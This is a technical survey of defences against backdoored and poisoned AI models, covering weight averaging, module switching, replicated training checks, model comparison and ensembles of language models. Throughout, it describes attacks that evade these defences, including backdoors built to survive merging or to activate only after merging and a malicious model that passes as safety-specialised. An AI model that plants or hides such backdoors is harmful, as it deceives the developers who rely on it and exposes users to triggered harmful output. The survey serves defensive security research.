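| Training data | The dataset, if the maker has published it | Overlap between undisclosed datasets |
| Supplier | The account, and the publisher's signature if there is one | Whether one person runs several accounts |
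| Architecture | The configuration file and the layout of the weights | Very little |

Architecture is the easiest of these to check, but using models with different architectures offers little protection against poisoned data. A difference in architecture is more useful for ruling out close relatives, because ordinary fine-tuning does not change a model's architecture. There are exceptions, because a developer can build part of one model into another, as Eagle2.5-8B shows.

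Comparing two models' wrong answers can show that they may share an origin. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A developer who saw such a match would have good reason not to count the models as independent votes. A low match would be weaker evidence that models can be counted separately, because fine-tuning can change a model's answers without removing its backdoor.

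Researchers are also developing formal ancestry tests, but these depend on incomplete records. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) checks its results against the base models that uploaders declare on Hugging Face, so those results may not hold when an uploader hides a model's origin. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that no intermediate model is missing from the collection. A supplier could break that assumption by fine-tuning a model twice and publishing only the second version.

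## Averaging the weights of several models

Weight averaging combines several models into one by taking the mean of each parameter. The merged model needs no more compute to run than one of the original models, and merging takes seconds and requires no training data. If one of the original models has a backdoor, averaging dilutes the weight changes that produce it. Averaging has often worked against ordinary backdoors when developers merge several models, but less reliably when they merge only two. However, researchers have since built backdoors that survive merging and others that appear only after merging.

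### How averaging dilutes a backdoor

Suppose $n$ models started from the same pretrained weights $\theta_0$, and fine-tuning changed the weights of model $i$ by $\Delta_i$. Their average is

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\theta_0+\Delta_i) = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i .$$

Now suppose every model learned the task through the same change $s$, and one model also has a change $b$ that creates a backdoor. The average is then $\theta_0 + s + b/n$. Averaging five models therefore keeps the task change in full but shrinks the backdoor change to a fifth of its size.

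If $k$ of the $n$ models have the same backdoor change $b$, the average contains $kb/n$. If the backdoor was already in the shared starting weights $\theta_0$, every model inherited it, so it stays at full strength however many models the developer merges.

This reasoning is only a rule of thumb, because shrinking a weight change does not shrink its effect in proportion. For example, a neuron that detects the trigger might output $\max(0,\,u-1)$ when the trigger is present, and the network might add $v$ times that output to the target class's score. If $u=4$ and $v=6$ in the compromised model, the trigger adds 18. If $u$ and $v$ are both 0 in clean models, averaging with one clean model gives $u=2$ and $v=3$, so the trigger adds 3, which is a sixth of the original amount instead of half. With two clean models, it adds about 0.67.

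However, the attacker only needs the target class to get the highest score. If the correct class normally leads by 2, the attack always works when the backdoored model is merged with one clean model and never works when it is merged with two. A developer can't work out from $b/n$ how many models are enough, and can't measure this without knowing the trigger.

Averaging weights also lacks two advantages of voting. It puts no limit on one member's influence, as Roux and colleagues showed in their federated-learning example, so an attacker who expects a merge can make the backdoor's change to the weights larger. A merged model gives only one answer, so the developer can no longer see when its members disagree.

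### Six text classifiers in one

Arora, He and colleagues (2024) were the first to propose merging models to remove backdoors, in *Here's a Free Lunch*. They fine-tuned copies of BERT on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. Five copies each had a different backdoor, made by poisoning 20% of the training data, that caused the model to label positive reviews as negative. The table shows attack success rates before and after averaging.

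| Trigger | Backdoored model alone | Averaged with one clean model | All five backdoored models averaged | All five and a clean model averaged | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words (BadNet) | 100.0% | 59.3% | 17.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| A fixed sentence | 100.0% | 34.7% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| A sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 20.6% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 37.2% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
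| Words typical of negative reviews | 81.5% | 58.0% | 48.6% | 47.5% | 41.4% |
| Average | 95.0% | 51.3% | 25.5% | 23.1% | 18.4% |

Merging all six models lowered the average attack success rate from 95.0% to 23.1%. The clean model's rate was 18.4%, so most of the remaining successes were not due to the backdoors. With only two classes, every triggered positive review that a clean model misclassifies counts as a successful attack, and some of these triggers reword the review. The merged model's clean accuracy was 92.9%, slightly above the backdoored models' average of 92.4%.

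Averaging the five backdoored models without the clean one protected against the backdoors almost as well. Each trigger activated a backdoor in only one model, so averaging in the other four diluted that backdoor. Heydari and colleagues' vote among seven backdoored image classifiers was favourable in the same way.

Attack success rates after averaging varied across the other tasks, largely because the clean models' rates varied too. For classifying news articles into four categories, averaging six models lowered the rate from 91.0% to 2.8%, compared with 2.1% for a clean model. On an offensive-language task, the rate fell from 96.8% to 50.5%, compared with 42.4% for a clean model. The difference between the merged and clean models was largest for judging whether a sentence answers a question, where their rates were 26.5% and 15.4%.

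The amount of poisoned data made little difference. With the synonym trigger, the merged model's attack success rate was 26.8% when attackers had poisoned 1% of the training data and 32.0% when they had poisoned 20%. Two more complex merging methods, which weight or trim each model's changes before combining them, had almost the same average result on SST-2 as plain averaging.

### When too few clean models are available

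Developers seldom have five other models trained on the same data. Arora and colleagues therefore merged a backdoored SST-2 model with clean models trained on reviews from IMDB, Yelp and Amazon. These are the attack success rates for three of the triggers:

| Clean models in the merge | Rare words | A fixed sentence | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 99.5% | 99.4% | 89.9% |
| Yelp | 84.8% | 72.9% | 82.3% |
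| Amazon | 78.0% | 23.9% | 68.8% |
| Yelp and Amazon | 22.3% | 6.2% | 44.7% |
| All three | 13.1% | 5.1% | 36.9% |

The IMDB model gave almost no protection, even though IMDB and SST-2 both consist of film reviews. Halving the backdoor's weight change left the rare-word trigger working 99.5% of the time, but quartering it reduced this to 13.1%. The neuron example would lead us to expect a sharp drop like this, though the paper does not trace its cause.

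The researchers also downloaded eight sentiment classifiers from Hugging Face without knowing how their makers had trained them. They merged each of the 28 possible pairs with a backdoored SST-2 model. The attack success rate dropped considerably, and for the trigger made of typically negative words it fell close to the clean model's rate. This is the most realistic of their tests, since a developer would find models to merge in the same way.

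How long each model has trained also matters. When the backdoored model had gone through its training data nine times and the one clean model it was averaged with only three times, the attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time, far more than with other combinations. Longer training probably moves the weights further, so the backdoored model's change outweighed the clean model's in the average. A developer usually can't tell how long a downloaded model has trained, and an attacker can easily train for longer. The results varied much less across 200 random combinations of all six models with different training lengths.

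Averaging also worked on some larger language models. One backdoor made a model produce a particular malicious text 98.5% of the time, and averaging the model with a single clean one cut this to 2.0%. However, the merged model was worse than the clean model at predicting the last word of a passage, scoring 55.5% compared with 61.8%. The backdoored model scored 50.0%.

### Which models can be averaged

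Arora and colleagues' method requires models with identical architectures and the same kind of output. A developer can average two sentiment classifiers built on BERT, but not one built on BERT and one built on Llama.

In practice the models also need a common starting point. Two networks trained from scratch can use different neurons for the same job, so averaging them would mix unrelated weights. Merging methods therefore usually combine models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model.

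A developer who averages weights usually can't follow the advice to combine models that have different base models. Arora and colleagues neutralised backdoors planted in BERT's weights before fine-tuning, but they did it by merging the backdoored models with others that had started from the original BERT.

### Recombining modules from different models

A developer can also build a new model by copying each part whole from one of the originals, instead of averaging the weights. Li, Arora and colleagues (2025) developed this idea in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* for cases with only two or three models available. They reason that a backdoor is a path through several parts of a network and that two backdoored models seldom use the same path, so replacing some of the parts should break the backdoor.

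RoBERTa-large, the main language model in their tests, has 24 layers. The method divides each layer into six modules, four that handle attention and two that process the result, so there are 144 modules to assign. It works as follows:

1. A search program looks for a good pattern of assignments. It penalises patterns in which connected modules come from the same original, because a backdoor's path could pass through them intact. It also favours patterns that use the originals equally and vary from layer to layer.
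2. The developer fills in the pattern with the actual models. With two models, A and B, there are two candidates, because A and B can swap places.
3. The developer uses 20 to 50 clean examples per class to choose a candidate. The software first estimates which class an attacker is most likely to have targeted and what internal features a trigger would produce. It then picks the candidate whose features on clean examples are furthest from these.

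The search took 2.6 hours for two models on an ordinary processor. It uses only the architecture, so a developer can reuse the pattern for other tasks and for some similar architectures.

A simplified calculation shows why switching might do better than averaging. In a network with two layers and no nonlinear steps, fine-tuning adds roughly two terms to the output, $a$ from the change in the first layer and $b$ from the change in the second. If $c$ is the pretrained output, two backdoored models produce $c+a_1+b_1$ and $c+a_2+b_2$. The averaged model produces the midpoint of these, while a switched model produces $c+a_1+b_2$ or $c+a_2+b_1$. Adding up each model's distances from the two originals gives

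$$\underbrace{\lVert (a_1-a_2)+(b_1-b_2)\rVert}_{\text{averaged}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\lVert a_1-a_2\rVert+\lVert b_1-b_2\rVert}_{\text{switched}} .$$

The total distance from a switched model to the two backdoored models is therefore at least as large as the averaged model's. This does not prove that the switched model is safer, because a model can be far from both and still respond to a trigger. The evidence for the method is mainly experimental. The table shows attack success rates on SST-2, averaged over the triggers in each merge.

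| Models combined | Averaging | Module switching |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words, clean | 39.3% | 12.2% |
| Synonyms, clean | 43.3% | 39.0% |
| Sentence structure, clean | 24.9% | 25.5% |
| Rare words, fixed sentence | 31.9% | 22.0% |
| Rare words, synonyms | 62.2% | 40.4% |
| Synonyms, sentence structure | 51.1% | 52.9% |
| Two with rare words, two with a fixed sentence | 31.9% | 20.5% |
| Two with rare words, two with synonyms | 62.2% | 55.7% |
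| Two with rare words, two with a sentence structure | 46.4% | 33.3% |

Module switching did much better than averaging when one of the models had the rare-word backdoor, and otherwise the two methods were fairly close. They were also close with three differently backdoored models, where averaging left attack success rates between 9.2% and 20.7% and switching left between 8.7% and 18.1%.

Much of the improvement came from choosing the right candidate. Over the six pairs of backdoored models, averaging the weights left a mean attack success rate of 40.2%. The mean was 37.2% for the switched candidates and 32.4% for those the selection step picked. Picking a candidate at random would therefore have lowered the rate by only three percentage points on average.

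The last three rows of the table cover merges in which some models share a backdoor. Averaging four models gave the same attack success rates as averaging one model of each kind, since two copies out of four carry as much weight as one out of two. Switching did better overall, but in the merge with synonyms, the synonym trigger still worked 60.3% of the time, compared with 50.3% for averaging. Each backdoor was absent from half of the models in its merge, so these results do not show what happens when all the models share one.

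Li and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the developer's pattern and trains the backdoor into the modules it keeps. Rerunning the search from a different random start produced other patterns, which left attack success rates of 14.3% and 31.5%, compared with 34.5% for averaging. On a harder dataset of photographs in 200 classes, switching removed more of the backdoors than averaging did but sometimes reduced clean accuracy by about four percentage points. The method has so far been limited to classifiers.

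### Backdoors that survive merging

The attackers in these tests mostly built backdoors for a model that people would use on its own. An attacker who expects the model to end up in a merge can do much better. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *BadMerging*, studied developers who merge image models trained for different tasks, such as recognising cars, flowers and traffic signs. These developers add only part of each model's change to the pretrained weights:

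$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i \Delta_i .$$

Setting every $\lambda_i$ to $1/n$ gives the plain average. The attacker supplies one model and knows neither the other models nor the values of $\lambda_i$.

The researchers first confirmed that merging weakens ordinary backdoors. Four existing attacks worked on 89% to 100% of triggered images before merging and on less than 30% after the developer merged six models. The simplest attack's success rate fell to 5% or less. The researchers' own attack, BadMerging, succeeded more than 96% of the time with every merging method they tried, and the merged models' clean accuracy hardly changed. Merging more models helped only slightly, and the attack still worked 92.5% of the time with eight models.

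The attack can also affect tasks that the attacker's model was never trained for. In one test, the malicious model classified everyday objects, and another supplier provided the model for German traffic signs. The merged model labelled 93% to 99% of signs containing the trigger as stop signs. A developer who trusts the traffic-sign supplier could therefore end up with a compromised sign classifier.

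BadMerging survives averaging because its trigger already misleads the clean pretrained model to some extent. The trigger fooled merged models 11% to 52% of the time even when no backdoor had been planted. Averaging with clean models can't dilute a weakness that those models share, and voting has the same problem. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025), which analyses backdoors as differences between sets of weights, calls such natural weaknesses in pretrained models "inherent triggers".

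Attacks designed to survive merging do not always succeed. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-Alignment Against Large Language Models*, adapted an earlier attack, Merge Hijacking, to make language models obey harmful requests. The attack worked at least 72.5% of the time after they merged the malicious model with one clean model. With two clean models, its success rate fell below 7% under two merging methods but was 91.7% under another.

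### Backdoors that appear only after merging

Testing each model before merging does not ensure that the merged model is harmless. Chen and colleagues describe a 2025 attack, MergeBackdoor, that uses several models which behave normally on their own but form a backdoored model when merged. The attacker has to supply all of the models, which makes the attack harder to carry out. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes another attack on language models, TrojanMerge, which undermines the merged model's safety training. The paper criticises earlier attacks for relying on triggers, such as visible patches or unusual words, that defenders can look for.

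In October 2026, Chen and colleagues showed that one malicious model is enough to put a backdoor in a merged model. The attacker publishes a language model that refuses harmful requests with or without the trigger. After a developer merges it with ordinary models from the same family, the merged model obeys harmful requests that contain the trigger. They tested this on models based on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-3.5-9B, using 120 harmful requests and three merging methods.

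| Model | Harmful requests answered, no trigger | Harmful requests answered, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious model before merging | 0% | 0% |
| Merged with one or two ordinary models | 0–17.5% | 85.8–95.8% |

In these figures, a reply counts as a success if it lacks the usual refusal phrases. When another language model judged whether the replies were harmful, the success rate with the trigger was 71.7% to 85.8%.

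Some merges in these tests were not true averages. In the main experiment with Qwen, the researchers added each model's change at full strength ($\lambda=1$). They also varied $\lambda$ in a merge with one ordinary model. A two-model average uses $\lambda=0.5$, and the attack still worked 91.7% of the time at $\lambda=0.4$. A plain average of five models would use $\lambda=0.2$, which is below the range in that test, so averaging many models might still weaken this attack.

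In Chen and colleagues' explanation, the malicious model's weights lie just inside the region where the model behaves safely, and merging moves them out of it. Other changes can have the same effect. When the researchers fine-tuned the malicious Qwen model on 200 examples of safe behaviour, without merging it, the backdoor became active and worked 95.8% of the time. A developer could therefore activate the backdoor while trying to make the model safer.

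Having the models vote would avoid this problem, which merging itself creates, because their weights stay separate and the malicious model still refuses harmful requests. Merging is also common. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone has more than 160 merged descendants on Hugging Face.

The researchers presented their malicious model as one specialised in safety, and it refused every harmful request in one benchmark. But it solved 60.1% of a set of programming problems, compared with 69.4% for the Llama model it came from. The lower score could raise suspicion, though a developer might attribute it to the specialisation.

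### Checking and repairing merged models

Chen and colleagues recommend testing the merged model even if every model in it has passed its own tests. They used BEAT, a detector meant to distinguish requests containing a trigger from ordinary ones. Its AUC was between 0.50 and 0.57 on the malicious models before merging, which is close to guessing, and between 0.94 and 1.00 after merging. A developer could run such a detector while the merged model is in use, since it examines incoming requests and does not require knowing the trigger in advance.

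Methods for removing a backdoor from a single model can also work when models are merged, depending on when they are applied. In tests on the Qwen model, setting the smallest 10% of the malicious model's weights to zero before merging stopped the attack completely. Fine-tuning before merging failed because it activated the backdoor, but fine-tuning the merged model reduced the attack success rate to below 25%. The attack was not designed to withstand either treatment, and an attacker who expected one might be able to get around it.

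Few defences target merging specifically. *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (2024) restricts which weight changes go into the merge, for developers who do not know which models have backdoors. *From Parameters to Feature Space* explains that removing a backdoor tends to reduce clean accuracy because the parameters that produce it overlap with those that the task needs. Its method, LFPM, therefore uses both the weights and the features they produce.

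The problem extends to image generators. *DiffSafeMerge* (2026) points out that existing defences for these models examine one suspicious model at a time and can't identify which of several unverified sources a risk came from. Finding the source is even harder once a developer has merged the models and discarded the originals. A developer who keeps the original files can leave out one model at a time, merge the rest again and see whether the suspicious behaviour stops.

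## Comparing models to find the compromised one

Averaging several models hides any disagreement between them, and voting resolves it without identifying the cause. A developer can instead treat disagreement as a sign that one of the models is compromised. They can compare the models while providers are still training them, after training, or on every input once the system is in use.

### Repeating parts of the training

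Many customers pay a cloud provider to train a model on their data. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, designed a check for these customers called Replicate Training To Detect (RTTD). To plant a backdoor, a provider has to teach the model something extra, so its model should differ from the ones that honest providers produce from the same job. The check works as follows:

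1. A main provider trains the model in short stretches and returns the weights after each one.
2. For some stretches, chosen at random, the customer sends the same starting weights, data and settings to several other providers too.
3. The customer measures the distance between every pair of returned models. The default measure, Zest, hides random parts of some reference pictures and records how this changes each model's answers. Two models are close if hiding the same parts affects them in the same way.
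4. The customer looks for the tightest cluster among these distances. With 16 providers there are 120 pairs. If at least eight providers are honest, at least 28 pairs consist of two honest ones, so the customer looks for the 28 distances that vary least.
5. A statistical test checks whether enough of the main provider's distances fit this cluster. If they don't, the customer treats the provider as malicious.

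In the main tests, eight of the 16 simulated providers were malicious, and each planted a different backdoor. Over 15 runs, RTTD caught all 120 malicious providers and wrongly flagged one of the 120 honest ones, so it classified 239 of 240 providers (99.6%) correctly. The paper's abstract gives 99.6% as the share of malicious providers identified, but in the detailed results that share is 100%.

RTTD also classified all five providers correctly when they fine-tuned BERT to sort news articles. But Zest works only on classifiers, and Jia and colleagues knew of no suitable distance measure for models that generate text.

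### Three providers, and the cost of checking

The statistical test needs about six honest providers to be right more than 95% of the time. If one of three providers is malicious, there is only one distance between honest models, so there is no cluster to find. Jia and colleagues got around this by sending the same job to each provider five times. The malicious provider returned the same backdoored model every time, but RTTD still identified it because ten of the 15 models were honest. If two malicious providers had worked together, most of the models would have been backdoored, and the method would probably have failed.

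If the customer checks $m$ stretches of $k$ steps each with $n$ providers, the extra training amounts to

$$m\,k\,(n-1)$$

steps. In the worst case, the attacker needs only one of the $T$ training steps to plant the backdoor, and the chance that a check covers that step is $mk/T$. One of the paper's examples divides the training into 45 stretches. Checking nine of them with 16 providers would cost as much as three additional full training runs and would cover a one-step attack 20% of the time. Checking all 45 would cost 15 additional runs. The real odds are better than this, because an attacker usually has to keep reinforcing a backdoor for it to last.

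### Attackers who know about the check

Jia and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how RTTD worked. One attacker trained with a lower learning rate (smaller changes at each step), which kept the backdoored model's weights close to the starting weights. The model could then escape detection by a comparison of raw weights, but not by Zest, which compares behaviour.

Another attacker also trained a clean model, then trained the backdoored model to copy the clean model's answers on partly hidden pictures. This made the backdoored model more similar to the clean ones, but it could still be told apart from them, even when the attacker knew which reference pictures the customer would use. By contrast, trigger inversion missed half of the backdoored models when the attacker cut the learning rate on poisoned examples to a hundredth of normal.

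RTTD is less accurate at the very start of training (74.0%), when chance has a large effect on how a model develops. But a backdoor planted that early may not last unless the provider reinforces it later.

### Why this does not work for a finished download

RTTD assumes that the providers do not collude and that no two malicious ones plant the same backdoor. It also assumes that the customer supplies the data, starting weights and settings, and collects the weights after each stretch of training. The providers can process the examples in different orders.

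Someone who downloads a finished model usually lacks the training data and the intermediate weights, and can't ask other suppliers to repeat part of the training. Finished models from different suppliers also differ for many harmless reasons, so the clean ones would not form a tight cluster.

RTTD would also miss a backdoor in a pretrained model that the customer supplies as the starting point, because every honest provider would return a model with the same backdoor, and these models would be close together. In the tests, RTTD correctly cleared honest providers who had continued training a backdoored model, but their models could still have contained the backdoor.

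*Verde* (Arun, 2025) compares results exactly instead of statistically. Its software fixes the order of calculations so that honest providers get identical results, down to the last bit, on different hardware. If two results differ, a dispute procedure determines which is correct, and the customer gets the right result as long as one provider is honest. This proves that a provider did the job as ordered, but the data or starting model could still contain a backdoor.

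A regulator with its own computers can train models for comparison instead of relying on other providers. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026), the regulator poses as a customer and orders a model, then trains 14 clean and 14 backdoored models from the same data and instructions. It flags the provider's model if that model's typical distance from the clean ones is too large. The triggers were whole categories of unrelated pictures rather than stickers or patterns.

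On CIFAR-10, this method correctly classified 26 of 28 ordinarily trained models as clean or backdoored, while K-Arm, a trigger-inversion method, got only 19 right. This method got all 28 right after adversarial training, which makes models resistant to small, misleading changes in a picture. However, it relies on 28 reference models, and a customer who can train that many has little need to pay someone else to train one.

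### Comparing two finished models

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Lie Detector*, compare two finished models that independent providers trained for the same task. The customer does not need the training records or a model known to be clean, but does need clean examples. The method has two stages:

1. Software searches for a trigger, much as in trigger inversion, but favours triggers that make the two models' internal features differ. It can compare models with different architectures.
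2. The customer fine-tunes both models on clean data and tries the trigger again. If its success rate on a model falls by more than 20 percentage points, the customer treats that model as backdoored.

The second stage, fine-tuning, is there because the search can also find patterns that fool a clean model. In six test settings, the search alone wrongly flagged 10% to 30% of clean models, and adding fine-tuning reduced this to zero. The table gives the wider results, with ranges across datasets and attacks.

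| Kind of model | Detection rate | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (sorts pictures into classes) | 97.5–100% | 0–5% |
| CLIP (matches pictures with text) | 90–100% | 0–5% |
| LLaVA (answers questions about pictures) | 90–95% | 0–10% |

These rates come from small samples, with only ten clean and ten backdoored models per attack for CLIP and LLaVA. Wang and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not know about the detector. An attacker who knew about it could build a backdoor that survives fine-tuning, as TransTroj's does, and it would pass the second stage. The comparison is also much less useful if both providers planted the same backdoor, because the trigger would then affect both models in similar ways.

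### Comparing a model with its ancestor

A developer who reuses a fine-tuned language model may be able to download the base model it came from. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the base model's weights from the suspicious model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Ordinary fine-tuning also affects some tokens more than others, so the method compares each token's score with its scores in about five clean models fine-tuned from the same base.

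For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens without running the suspicious model. Across 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, the top-ranked token was always part of the trigger. An early version of the method wrongly flagged two of six clean models when used to decide whether a model had a backdoor. Adjusting for the overall size of each model's weight changes removed both false alarms.

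An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When Khilar trained backdoored models to keep the trigger's score low, the method failed to identify the trigger, while the backdoor still worked every time and clean accuracy did not change. The experiments also provide little evidence about models with more than about a billion parameters.

This comparison requires models built from the same base model, whereas voting is safer when the models come from different ones. It also cannot find a backdoor that was already in the base model, because the subtraction cancels out what the models share.

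### Checking each decision against a public model

A developer can also keep using the suspicious model and check its answers one at a time. *NTD*, short for "non-transferability enabled backdoor detection" (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2021), does this with a feature extractor from a public pretrained model. The method relies on the backdoor not carrying over to a model that the attacker has not tampered with.

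Suppose the suspicious model labels a picture of a cow as an elephant because the picture contains a trigger. The system uses the extractor to compare the picture with a few trusted elephant pictures and raises an alarm if the similarity is too low. The extractor needs no further training, and it can even have its own backdoor, as long as the same trigger does not activate it.

The developer sets the similarity threshold using clean pictures. A stricter threshold catches more triggered inputs but also flags more ordinary ones. The results in the table use one threshold for all faces, one for all traffic signs, and a separate one for each animal.

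| Attacker's target class | Triggered inputs missed | Ordinary inputs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Faces of 79 people | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Chinese traffic signs | 3.5% | 3.9% |
| Cats | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| Sheep | 11.3% | 4.9% |
| Dogs | 23.5% | 6.7% |

Dogs vary a lot in appearance and share features with other four-legged animals, so the extractor struggled to tell whether a picture showed a dog. The test may have been too easy for dogs, sheep, horses and cattle, because Li and colleagues left the other three out of the pictures they contrasted with each animal. The method would probably miss more attacks that made the model label a cow as a horse.

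### Why almost every alarm is false

Even a small false-alarm rate becomes expensive when a system checks every input. Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that contain the trigger, $d$ the share of those that raise an alarm, and $f$ the share of ordinary inputs that do. The chance that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

Suppose one input in 100,000 contains a trigger, which always makes the two models being compared disagree. Suppose also that two clean models would disagree on 5% of ordinary inputs, and that the compromised model behaves like a clean one when there is no trigger. If every disagreement raises an alarm, a million inputs would produce 10 real alarms and about 50,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 5,000 would be real.

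If a person needs 30 seconds to review each alarm, finding the 10 triggered inputs by reviewing every alarm would take 417 hours, or more than ten working weeks. Reviewing a random 1% of the alarms would take about four hours but would have only a 10% chance of including any of the triggered inputs.

The face-recognition check does better. At the rates in the table, it would catch nearly all of the 10 triggered inputs in a million and raise about 7,000 false alarms. Reviewing the alarms would still take 58 hours. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000 ordinary inputs.

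Reviewing the disagreements would still uncover many ordinary mistakes, because when two classifiers disagree about a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong. A developer who wants only to find backdoors would do better to compare whole models, since one false alarm per 120 honest providers, the rate in RTTD's tests, is much easier to investigate.

### What to do after an alarm

The system can withhold its answer, pass the input to a person, or use another model's answer. *CleanGen* (2024) automates the third option for language models. It compares the probabilities that the suspect model and a reference model assign to each token. If the suspect model's probability is much higher, the system uses the reference model's choice and continues from there. Nobody has to review the alarm, but a false alarm can still change a good answer.

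Wen, Mendonça and colleagues studied systems that can withhold answers in *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (2025). The system needs two models to agree when three are working, and if only two are working, it skips the decision unless they agree. It also regularly reloads the models from a safe copy, one at a time, without waiting for an alarm.

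The researchers calculated each design's reliability from the accuracy of normal and damaged traffic-sign classifiers:

| Working models at the start | Reliability without regular restoring | Reliability with regular restoring |
|---|---|---|
| One | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Two | 94.4% | 96.7% |
| Three | 90.3% | 95.3% |

A combination of two models scored higher than a combination of three because the calculation did not count skipped decisions as errors. The advantage might disappear in a system that always has to make a decision.

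Wen and colleagues then tested three object detectors in simulated cars. Without regular restoring, the cars had collisions in 33 of 40 drives. They had none when the system restored a model every three seconds. On one route, the car had a collision in one of five drives when the system restored a model every five seconds, and in three of five when it restored one every nine seconds. If the detectors disagreed, the car kept its speed and steering unchanged, which could be dangerous if something was in the road.

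These results may overstate how well restoring works, even against the faults tested. Two-thirds of the time, the simulation chose a damaged model to restore, but a real system might not know which model was damaged. The faults were also random changes to the weights of initially sound models. If a downloaded model already has a backdoor, so does the stored copy, and reloading that copy won't remove it. Restoring helps when an attacker alters a model after deployment, provided the stored copy is clean.

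A developer should replace a backdoored model with one from a different source, ideally one derived from a different pretrained model. If the developer has only two models, a disagreement between them does not show which one to replace. A third model can suggest which one is faulty, but the developer should check the outlier before discarding it, because the other two may share a mistake or a backdoor.

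## Combining the answers of language models

Classifiers pick from a fixed list of classes, so their votes are easy to count. Language models can write the same correct answer in many ways. If three models explain how to reset a password, all three explanations may be right without sharing a sentence, and a count of exact matches would give each one vote.

Developers can combine the answers of language models in four main ways. They can take a vote on short answers extracted from each text, combine the models' probabilities for the next token, select one of the complete answers, or have another model write a synthesis. A compromised model influences the result differently in each case.

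### Voting on extracted answers

For a maths problem or a multiple-choice question, ordinary software can extract the final number or letter from each model's answer and count the votes. The vote-margin condition then applies as it does to classifiers. However, the vote does not cover the rest of the text. Likewise, two programs could pass the same tests even though one also sends a file to an attacker.

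Agents have the same problem, because they act as well as answer. *MADBench* (2026), a set of security tests for systems in which several models debate a question, notes that such a system can give the correct answer and still carry out an unauthorised action.

### Combining next-token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from a fixed vocabulary. Developers can therefore combine several models by averaging their probabilities for the next token, adding the most probable token to the text, and repeating. This is soft voting on every token, so a very confident compromised model can outweigh the others. Once it has determined a few tokens, the clean models have to continue from text that the attacker chose.

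*Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* tested this on trained backdoors. The backdoors were fingerprints, which owners plant in their models so that a secret prompt produces a particular reply that proves ownership. The researchers acted as a thief who combines several stolen models to suppress these replies. A developer would likewise want an ensemble to suppress the effects of a malicious backdoor. The researchers used ten secret prompts for each model.

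Plain averaging did not reliably suppress fingerprint replies. In tests with two main models and three kinds of fingerprint, it suppressed an average of 60% of these replies with two models in the ensemble, 45% with three and 35% with four. Individual results ranged from 0% to 100%. The tests used so few prompts that the decline in suppression may be partly due to chance, but adding models clearly did not make averaging reliable.

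A token filter worked much better. At each step, every model lists its 20 most probable tokens, and the system discards tokens that appear on only one list before averaging the probabilities. If two lists have nothing in common, it keeps both. In the main tests with three models, this suppressed every fingerprint reply, and the ensemble did at least as well on ordinary benchmarks as its best member. Fine-tuning a single model on clean data suppressed none of the replies, and merging it with a clean copy had no effect in 15 of 18 tests.

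The filter works because clean models rarely list the tokens of a strange fingerprint reply. It would probably be less effective against a backdoor that changes "yes" to "no" or replaces a secure function with a common insecure one. Clean models may well list both options, so the result would again depend on the average.

### Checking one model against another

*CleanGen* replaces a suspect model's tokens when a reference model gives them a much lower probability. Its main tests used a threshold ratio of 20, so it would replace a token with a probability of 90% under the suspect model and 3% under the reference model. The reference model is less capable than the suspect model. To save time, the suspect model generates four tokens before each check.

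Without a defence, five backdoors succeeded between 20% and 77% of the time. CleanGen reduced these rates to between 0% and 3%, and answers took about 30% longer on average. When the reference model had a different attacker's backdoor, the success rate was no higher than 5%. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) later tested CleanGen on two other backdoors, whose success rates fell from 90.0% and 99.6% to zero. That test used a clean reference model suited to the same task, and the paper limits its conclusion to such cases.

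The same comparison is a poor way to detect triggered answers. Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DualSentinel*, used it to flag whole answers from two backdoored language models. It caught 87% to 100% of triggered answers but also flagged 75% to 100% of ordinary ones. They explain that a strong model is often confident about a good answer when a weaker reference model is not.

These results are compatible with CleanGen's, which replaced fewer than 5% of the tokens in ordinary answers. Even if the system replaced only 1% of tokens, independently of one another, 63% of 100-token answers would contain at least one replacement. Most replacements do little harm to an answer, but raising an alarm for each one would flag too many ordinary answers to be useful.

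A backdoor in the reference model could also compromise this design. If the input contains the backdoor's trigger, the reference model may give normal tokens a very low probability, which would make the suspect model's harmless text look suspicious. The system would then replace that text with the attacker's. CleanGen's tests with backdoored reference models measured attacks on the suspect model, so they do not rule this out.

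### Having models score one another's code

McDanel (2025), in *Beyond Trusting Trust*, proposes that several models each write a program for the same request and then score one another's work. Let $L(c_i, M_j)$ be the average log probability per token that model $M_j$ gives to program $c_i$. With $n$ models, the program's score is

$$S(c_i) = -\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i} L(c_i, M_j).$$

A low score means that the other models assign the program a high probability, and the system keeps the program with the lowest score. If one model inserts malicious code, the others should assign that code a low probability.

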